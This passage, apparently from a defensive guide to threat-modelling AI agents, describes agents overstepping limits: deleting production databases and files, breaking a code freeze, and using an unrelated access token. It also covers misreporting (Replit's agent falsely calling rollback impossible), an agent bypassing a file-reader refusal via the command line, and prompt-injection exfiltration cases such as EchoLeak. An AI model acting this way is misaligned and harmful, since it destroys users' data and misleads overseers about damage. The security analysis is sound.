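Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy on a different scale, A.0 to A.5, adapted from one for driverless cars. Their examples confirm that agents with the same autonomy can differ in efficacy. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3, although AlphaGo is confined to a board game and Claude can operate a computer. The vocabulary also varies. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "agency" for what an agent can perceive and affect, while the glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for what an agent can reach.

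The same tools are riskier at level 5 than at level 4 because at level 4 an approver can catch errors before they take effect. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and an approver catches nine of every ten errors. Over 2,000 payments, the agent makes ten errors. One gets through with approval, and all ten get through without it. Safin and Balta conclude that an operator who removes human checks should also reduce what the agent can do. They argue that an agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can reasonably run by itself, and that a powerful one that updates official records can be acceptable if a person triggers each step. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch that isn't based on measurements.

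The payment example assumes that the approver stays alert. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on trust, apparent risk, time and fatigue. An agent classed as level 4 can therefore operate at close to level 5 when its approver is tired.

Anthropic's data suggest that people give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. That is plausible, but an interruption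 cannot reverse what the agent has already done, so it is a poor substitute for approval when an action is hard to undo.

Anthropic found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls to its public interface. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, so people were least often involved in the work that a reviewer would probably have found hardest to follow. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and it had no access to any review that customers carried out elsewhere.

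### Four questions about what an agent can do

Both ways of sorting capabilities miss distinctions that matter to a defender. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give every observing agent the same score, whether it can read one receipt or the whole payroll. Stein counts a phone call to an employee and a change to a database as the same kind of action, although the call has an effect only if the employee responds. Neither has a separate category for what remains after the agent stops. For example, memory tools count as reasoning in NIST's categories, even though a stored note can influence a later session.

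Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, includes time through a dimension called temporal coherence. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe it as the ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. This describes the agent itself, but a defender also needs to know what the agent leaves behind. For example, a forgotten scheduled task can keep sending emails with no coherent agent behind it.

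Four questions cover these gaps while keeping the useful distinctions:

| Capability | Question for the defender | Example for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What can the agent read or sense? | Receipts, travel plans and any bank details its login can open |
| Direct change | What can it alter with its own tools? | The amount on a claim, or a file in a shared folder |
| Effects through others | What can it get people or other agents to do? | A manager approves a claim because the agent's summary was misleading |
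| Persistence | What continues after its session ends, here or on other machines? | A note in memory that changes how it handles the next claim |

The first two rows of the table follow Stein's perception and action tools. The third combines the mediated environment in the efficacy matrix with the tools for human and agent interaction that NIST lists under action. Reasoning has no row because it affects the outside world only through what the agent then does or says.

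One action can belong in several rows. If the expense agent writes a false policy into a shared document, it changes the document directly, may mislead colleagues who read it, and leaves the policy there for other agents to read. The defender should record all three effects, since each may need a different safeguard.

### Reversibility, scale and speed

A list of capabilities should indicate how harmful each one could be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that adding speed, scale and reversibility could improve their matrix, and the same qualifiers work for each of the four capabilities.

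Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and how difficult that would be. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When an expense agent overwrites a draft claim, all three conditions may hold. If it emails bank details to a stranger, the third does not hold, even if someone deletes the email from the company's server.

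Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes, from R0, which includes calls that only read, to R4, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows a limited difference that the person responsible accepts. In their draft ratings of 536 MCP tools, 333 are R0 and 115 are R4. Anthropic looked at calls that agents had made and judged only 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. The figures are compatible because Waghmare and Sufi rated each tool by the broadest effect an agent could have with it. An operator planning for the worst case should therefore start from what the available tools could do.

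The ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some disagreements were about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it, which a tool's description may not reveal. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Safin and Balta's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy erased edits that another writer had made in the meantime. They also point out that human approval determines who authorises an action but doesn't affect whether anyone can undo it.

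Scale is how many people, records or machines the agent could affect, including through repeated actions and other copies of itself. For example, a wrong exchange rate in a shared table affects every employee who travels, rather than just the one employee affected by a wrong amount on a single expense claim.

An agent's speed matters relative to how quickly someone can notice and respond. A bank transfer that waits overnight leaves time to check it, unlike one that settles in seconds. Speed and scale can also make a reversible action irreversible in practice. If an agent corrupts ten records a second and an operator stops it after five minutes, it will have damaged 3,000 records. At one minute per record, a clerk would need 50 hours to restore them.

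### What the four questions leave out

These questions do not measure the probability of harm. Two agents with identical tools can behave very differently, because the model influences how often an agent makes mistakes or ignores a limit. They also leave out who might exploit a capability and how, which threat lists cover. A defender has to note the level of autonomy separately.

Skill is also missing, and a better model can do more with the same browser. Existing measurements only partly show how much more. Lassiter and Bent surveyed methods for evaluating agents and found that they remain limited or inconsistent in some areas. One metric in their survey gives an agent a point for the best use of a tool, takes one away for misuse and deducts half a point for ignoring a better tool. Because the metric scores only how well an agent uses its tools, an agent could get a perfect score while stealing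 files.

The three qualifiers also do not measure severity. Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime. A company can repay an employee whose wages went to the wrong account, but the employee may already have missed a rent payment.

Finally, the questions cover only one operator's agents. Neither the questions nor a company's own inventory of tools would reveal a danger that arises only when many operators' agents act alike, such as simultaneous withdrawals that leave a bank short of cash. Stein considers such structural risks mostly theoretical so far.

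## What can an agent observe, and why is reading a risk in itself?

A cautious operator may let an agent read but not write. This stops the agent from corrupting records such as payments, but it doesn't protect the information in them. The agent can leak anything it reads through any channel open to it, and the text may contain instructions from someone else.

### What agents can read

An agent's tools, logins and sensors usually reach much more than a single task requires. The expense agent could have any of these sources:

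| Source | What the task needs | What else the same access may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A folder of receipts | Contracts, payroll and medical notes on a shared drive |
| Email and chat | The hotel's confirmation | Private conversations and password-reset messages |
| Screens | The claim form | Other open windows and incoming notifications |
| Browsing sessions | The airline's booking page | Every site where the employee is still logged in |
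| System logs | The reason an upload failed | Colleagues' names and working hours, and passwords that software logged by mistake |
| Stored credentials | The key to the expense system | Everything that the other keys in the same place can open |
| Cameras and other sensors | A photo of a paper receipt | The faces, voices and locations of people nearby |

An agent may be able to read the same source in several ways. Stein points out that ChatGPT, for example, can read a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code that has an access token. An operator who removes only the Drive tool may therefore leave the files exposed.

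### Reading on request and standing observation

An agent reads on request when it opens something for a current task, such as one hotel bill. In standing observation, it can keep reading without a new request, for example by watching an inbox for invoices or taking regular screenshots so that it can help when needed.

Standing observation collects far more than an agent needs to handle expenses. An agent that captures the screen every 30 seconds during an eight-hour day takes 960 screenshots, most of them unrelated to that task. Some may show messages from colleagues who don't know the agent exists.

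Continuous observation also makes an attacker's job easier. If an agent reads email only on request, an instruction planted in an email has no effect until someone asks about that email. An agent that watches the inbox reads it on arrival, possibly at night when nobody is supervising. An operator can reduce both problems by limiting the hours and windows an agent observes and by deleting what it no longer needs.

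### What many records reveal together

Access controls usually apply to one record or folder at a time, but several harmless records can reveal something sensitive in combination. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees runs an anonymous staff survey. One critical response mentions a trip to Leeds in March, a Tuesday night in a hotel and a food allergy. Travel records show that 40 employees went to Leeds that month. Five of them stayed on a Tuesday, and only one of those five claimed for a special meal. An agent with access to both the survey and the travel records could name the critic, even though no single file contains that information.

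A determined colleague could do the same, but it would take hours of searching, whereas an agent can do it as a by-product of answering a vague question. The inference can also be wrong. If somebody else on the trip had an allergy but never claimed for a meal, the agent would identify the wrong person, who might find it hard to clear their name.

The defender therefore has to judge how sensitive the information an agent can read becomes when combined. Keeping the survey and the travel records in separate sessions, with no shared memory, prevents this inference more reliably than telling the agent not to identify anyone.

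### How information leaves and instructions arrive

An agent needs only one outgoing channel to disclose what it has read. Email is the obvious one, but there are many others. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any tool that can make a web request can pass data to an outsider, even if the request only loads an image.

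An agent can leak sensitive information without any attacker involved. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks an agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. In another task, a user asks the agent to send information to someone who shares a name with other contacts. An agent that doesn't check the tweets or the recipient could leak the information while trying to do what the user asked.

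An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent disclose information. In an example from Anthropic, an email contains hidden instructions for any agent that summarises the inbox to forward the last month's internal messages. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, exposed private data that Copilot could read on the victim's behalf. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, which dates the disclosure to June 2025, the attack needed only one crafted email in the victim's inbox. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the attack took effect when they later asked Copilot a question.

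Microsoft fixed the flaw. Willison lists Copilot with more than a dozen other products where researchers had found similar leaks since 2023. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. Such a fix stops the leak but does not make the assistant any harder to mislead.

Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a later repair of this kind, to a leak in Salesforce's Agentforce assistant that researchers disclosed in September 2025. A stranger could plant instructions through a public enquiry form that made the assistant disclose the email addresses of potential customers. One domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites had expired, and the researchers were able to register it. The company corrected the list and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

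### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally.

He advises users never to combine all three. He argues that a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, so any filter will sometimes fail, and an attacker can keep trying until it does. He considers a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Removing one of the three capabilities works no matter how persuasive the attacker's text is.

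The outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that planted text can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison likes the design because it relies on fixed rules that an attacker cannot override by manipulating the model. However, he infers that ChatGPT's default settings are not robust against a determined attacker.

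The trifecta describes only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to delete a folder causes harm without sending any data out.

It can also be hard to confirm that a channel is closed. The web-reading tool in Anthropic's Claude could visit only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The restriction should have prevented an attacker from using an address to carry data, but in July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used the exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following such links.

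The rule also makes assistants less useful, because people want them to read email, look things up in their files and reply, and those three functions make up the trifecta. A vendor can restrict its own product, but users who connect tools from several suppliers may recreate the combination without noticing. Even a single connector can combine all three capabilities, as Willison found with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

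### The Rule of Two

Meta took up the idea and extended it beyond data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these. If a task requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

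Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant that could receive a malicious message. The operator can let it read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real private data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might first search the open web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the agent may have picked up a malicious instruction on the web.

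Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because "change state" covers the damage that his trifecta leaves out. He soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, when an agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He also posted this objection as simonw (2025) in a discussion of the article.

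The disagreement depends partly on what "sensitive" means. If it covers every system whose alteration would matter to someone, an agent without property B can do little damage. If it covers only systems that the operator has labelled confidential, such an agent could still fill a public forum with spam or wreck a shared calendar. An operator who uses the rule should adopt the broader definition, which includes other people's systems.

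The exception for human approval is also weak. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which 1,053 paid developers supervised a coding agent. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. Most standing observation happens in the background.

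Two of the rule's boundaries are unclear. Meta does not specify whether writing to an agent's memory counts as changing state. This matters because starting a new session removes a planted instruction only if nothing carries over, and an agent with a memory can bring the instruction back. Trust is also hard to define. Meta suggests treating close friends as trusted senders, but an attacker who takes over a friend's account would then be trusted too.

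Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes. The rule works best as a check during design. Breaking it requires a strong justification, and a configuration that satisfies it still needs a full threat model.

### Does an agent that only observes have any effect?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix gives every observation-only agent a score of zero for causal impact. Stein more cautiously describes agents with sensor-style tools but no tools to act as "limited in their direct impact". The leak from Claude's web-reading tool supports Stein's wording. The tool functions as a perception tool because it only fetches pages, but fetching a page sends a request to someone else's computer, and that request was enough to leak personal details.

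An agent that reads only local files and shows its answers to one employee has no such channel. Its influence depends on that employee, who may approve a false claim because of a misleading summary. The agent can also affect people without producing output, since staff who know it reads their messages may stop writing candidly.

An agent that only reads still has an effect if its reading triggers an outside request, someone sees its output or someone knows it is watching. An agent that avoided all three would be useless. Read-only access is much safer than permission to change records, but operators should not assume it carries no risk. They should rate the risk by how sensitive the material is and where the output goes.

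### Testing whether agents leak

Seah and colleagues report on tests by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and by the European Commission. Singapore led the part on data leakage and fraud. The testers gave 79 leakage tasks in nine languages to two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one. All the tools were simulated, so no real data could leak.

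The leakage tasks fell into three groups. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed only by refusing outright. In others, the request was harmless but a file or other tool result contained a planted instruction to send private data to a third party. The remaining tasks had no attacker, and the agent had to notice a stray password or ask which of several contacts the user meant.

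The exercise counted an agent as failing if it leaked data or refused a harmless task. In the group without an attacker, an agent could also fail because it was unable to operate the tools. An agent that did nothing would therefore score badly without disclosing anything. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether agents are both safe and useful, but the overall failure rate doesn't measure how often data leaked. A defender who wants to know that needs separate counts for each type of failure.

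People scored the agents' behaviour and could refer to the verdicts of two other language models. The testers also measured how often each model's verdict differed from the human one, because many larger tests rely on models as judges. Seah and colleagues treat the methods as more important than the scores and intend the exercise to improve future tests. The tools were simulated, which makes the exercise less realistic. It is therefore better evidence about how to test for leakage than about how much deployed agents leak.

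### How often prompt injection succeeds

The trifecta and the Rule of Two are both based on the assumption that nobody can rely on a model to resist planted instructions. Developers now publish test results that bear on this assumption, often in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's unusually detailed 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without "probes", which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. It also covers "auto mode", which adds a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls.

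| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Defences against injection | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | None | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 200 per scenario | None | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Controlling a computer | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
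| Browsing | 10 per scenario | None | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding figures are high partly because the attacker, an automated system from the security firm Gray Swan, had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this highly permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well and they risk detection with each attempt. The browsing test was easier for the defender because it reused attacks developed against an older model.

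The model an operator selects may also not be the one that handles every request. When a safety filter detects a request about hacking, Anthropic's products pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. An operator therefore needs to know which models will read the untrusted text.

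### Comparing models and counting attempts

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that tests several developers' models with attacks drawn from public competitions. It estimates the probability that an attacker succeeds against each model within a given number of attempts. In Anthropic's card, this probability for Fable 5.1 is 0.1 per cent with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reaches 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most others fall between 24 and 53 per cent. The Claude models had no defences specific to injection in this test. Anthropic understands that other developers' public versions may have had extra safeguards.

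These scores depend heavily on the set of attacks. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The later card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, but the test had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the switch to older models was now active. Defenders should compare models only within one version of the test.

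The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of model. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The formula predicts about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100, so attempts are evidently not independent. Repeated attacks fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an operator cannot work out the risk to a particular agent from an average.

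Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can reach many targets. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, an email sent to 10,000 agents would mislead ten on average. Many agents share a model, so the successes could also cluster, with most campaigns failing everywhere and an occasional one working on a large share of its targets.

### Are the defences good enough to relax the rules?

Anthropic's strongest evidence for auto mode comes from an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code with auto mode in July 2026. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. In the study with 1,053 developers, Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. An operator has good reason to prefer auto mode to constant requests for approval.

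Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the attempts were independent. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is better to treat the 72 scenarios as the sample, which raises the limit to about 4 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

New kinds of attack are the greater concern. According to Willison, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all of them. The result shows that resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak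 evidence that a defence will withstand new ones, though it does not show that auto mode would fail, because the defences tested are older than auto mode.

Published figures also vary in quality. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on one type of connection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic quietly disclosed those models' weaker resistance to injection beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation contains comparable regressions. A newer model is not always safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious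 instructions.

Resistance has improved, and the best current defences stop most known attacks. Schneier considers a general solution impossible, but he also sees much better protection in specific cases. Those defences may be enough for an agent whose worst leak would be embarrassing. If a single leak would be disastrous, the operator should still remove one of the trifecta's capabilities, because the published rates do not rule out a successful attack.

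### The defender's questions

Threat modellers should test what an agent can read, because a block on one tool may not apply to another. In November 2025, Willison reported that Google's coding agent Antigravity had refused to use its file reader to open a protected file containing access keys, but had then read the file through the command line. He recommends that any keys an agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, to reduce the damage if they leak.

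Every hotel and airline that sends a receipt can write to the expense agent's sources, as can every colleague with access to the shared folder and anyone who knows the company's email address. A source counts as untrusted if even one outsider can add text to it. Attackers may not need specialist knowledge of an agent, even an obscure one. When Lambda pitted attacking agents against defending ones, many of the 1,433 successful attacks used persuasive patterns that worked across different kinds of business.

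The defender should list the ways an agent's output can leave the system, including web requests, images, links and log files as well as messages. A list of approved sites helps only if outsiders cannot collect data through those sites. In January 2026, researchers showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's own service was on the approved list.

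An agent can observe people who have not agreed to it. The employee who installs an expense agent has accepted its access, but the colleagues in the email threads, the guests on a badly redacted hotel bill and the people in the background of a photo have not. They cannot change the agent's settings and may never learn that it read anything about them. The operator can block its access to shared mailboxes, crop images before it sees them, delete material about other people promptly and tell colleagues when an agent is monitoring a channel they use.

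## What can an agent change directly in software, finance and physical equipment?

An agent that can write as well as read can do damage without leaking anything. Its direct effects are the changes it makes with its own tools, not through a person or another agent. They range from editing a sentence to moving a machine. How much a change matters depends largely on whether someone can undo it, who can do so and how long it takes.

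| What the agent changes | Example | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | It overwrites a folder of receipts | The user, if a separate copy or version history exists | Minutes |
| Databases | It deletes approved claims | An administrator with a backup | Hours, with the possible loss of newer entries |
| Cloud services | It removes the servers behind the expense system | Engineers can rebuild the servers, but only the provider may still have the data | Hours to days |
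| Accounts and permissions | It lets every employee approve claims | An administrator who still has access | Minutes for the setting, but not for what people did with it |
| Money | It pays a claim into a stranger's account | The bank or the recipient | Minutes to weeks, or never |
| Physical equipment | It starts a pump at the wrong moment | Nobody, if the pump injures someone | Days to months for repairs |

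The rows are roughly ordered by consequence, but there are many exceptions. For example, a mistaken payment of £50 would harm a company less than losing the only copy of its product's source code.

### Files and code

Files are easy to restore if a copy exists somewhere the agent cannot write. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Anthropic's Claude a routine page-renumbering task, and Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that the agent could not reach, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

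A developer reported a worse outcome in September. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) says the developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went smoothly, but in the eleventh the agent cleared out a test area containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the original files. It followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were due for deletion. Cross says the deletion took 103 seconds.

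The developer used Git, a system that records earlier versions of files, but the agent had access to the stored versions and deleted them as well. The only source for this story is one person's social media post, which is no longer online.

If no copy of deleted work survives, people may have to redo it. A Swedish television show lost a finished season in October 2026, and because the backup system had also failed, the producers had to recut every episode from raw footage, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blames human error rather than an agent, but the work would be just as hard to recover if an agent had deleted it.

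Before release, a developer can reverse a bad code edit like any other edit. After release, other people run the code, so going back to the old version stops further damage but does not repair the damage already done.

### Databases

A live database changes constantly, so restoring last night's backup discards today's valid entries. Recovery can be confusing even when it succeeds, as the accident with Replit's coding agent in July 2025 shows.

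Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the live database despite his freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says that he tried one and reported on 19 July that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

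An agent's account of the damage it did is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to do next. A user who believed this account might have given up on data that was still recoverable. The same caution applies to an agent's explanation of its motives. Replit's agent said it had panicked, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, as it generates any other text, so it is not a reliable record of the cause.

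The next day the agent broke another freeze, and Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode. The separation matters most because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

Lemkin also found that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. False records can be harder to deal with than deleted ones because they may go unnoticed. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent starts entering wrong bank details. If nobody notices until day 40, every remaining backup contains errors.

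### Cloud services

Companies rent servers, storage and databases from cloud providers, and software can create or remove all of them with a few commands. One mistaken command can therefore take down everything that runs on them.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, describes losing its whole online course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a written plan. Terraform keeps a list of what it has already built in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

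1. With no state file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two.
3. The agent put the old file in place of the current one. Terraform's list now described the live course platform.
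4. The agent announced that it would have Terraform remove everything on its list, which it called cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it proceed.

The command removed the database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups. The platform had held two and a half years of coursework, including more than 1.9 million rows in one table. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had paid for faster support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill.

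Claude had earlier advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### How credentials set the blast radius

An agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do, depends on what it can reach with the credentials it is given and any it finds while working, rather than on its task.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 when an AI coding agent deleted it. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, from Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it met a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the equivalent of a disk. It looked for a token, a type of access key, found one in an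 unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The task required access to a test system. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could delete anything in his account at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The token's actual permissions determined how much damage the agent could do, and they were much wider than either the task or the token's purpose required.

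Railway kept its routine backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

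Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists cover fewer projects or environments, so one restricted to the test system should have protected the live database. But Crane needed a token that could change web addresses without being able to delete volumes, and Abdelwahab does not describe one.

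Other customers could not count on the same recovery. Eleven days earlier, someone had lost a volume through the same programming interface, with no sign that an agent was involved. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone answering another customer distinguished between deleting a volume, for which Railway had safeguards, and running a destructive command inside a database. An operator should find out which deletions a provider can reverse before giving an agent the ability to delete data.

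Agents' tools often have more access than they need. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, observe that MCP servers, the small programs that supply agents with tools, often run with all the privileges of the agent that starts them. They propose a permission list for each server, modelled on the one for Android apps, and a separate program that blocks everything not on the list. They generated lists automatically and sent 96 to the servers' developers. Based on the replies, 80.9 per cent were correct without changes. Enforcement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds. A permission list will not stop a tool that is allowed to delete storage volumes from deleting the wrong one.

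### Accounts and permissions

An agent that manages accounts can change how much damage those accounts could do, including its own. Tools for managing accounts are already widely used. Among high-stakes action tools downloaded worldwide, Stein found that the most popular server manages permissions in Google Workspace and sends emails.

An administrator can usually reverse a permission change in minutes, but this doesn't undo what people did with the permission. If the expense agent gives every employee the right to approve claims and nobody notices for three hours, the company has to check all the approvals made in that time, some of which may already have led to payments. Anyone who copied confidential files while they had access still has the copies.

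Removing access can do more harm than granting it. If an agent disables the last administrator's account, nobody inside the company can repair the mistake, and the provider may ask for proof of identity before it helps. An operator can prevent this by keeping an emergency administrator account whose credentials no agent can read or change.

### The model's error and the permission behind it

Each of these accidents required both a bad decision by the model and a setup that let the decision take effect. Separating the two helps a defender see which can be fixed, and by whom. In December 2025, an AWS tool for tracking cloud costs also went down after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes.

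| Accident | The model's error | What let it matter | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | It changed data during a freeze | Development work had access to live data, and the freeze was only an instruction | A rollback that the agent had called impossible |
| AWS, December 2025 | It reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | The affected tool served one region |
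| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | It swapped the state files and removed everything listed | Two projects shared one setup, and the owner let the command run | A copy held by the provider |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | It deleted a volume without checking what was on it | A stored token covered the whole account, and deletion took effect at once | The provider's off-site backups |

Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report that the AWS interruption lasted 13 hours and resulted from a decision by Kiro. Amazon instead blamed user error, "not AI", and said the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It described the disruption as extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

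Amazon is right that the accident could not have happened without the permission, but the agent chose the deletion. An engineer with the same role might have used it for years without rebuilding a live system to make a small change, so a role that is tolerable for a person can be too broad for an agent. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense whether the accident is blamed on the permission or on the agent's decision.

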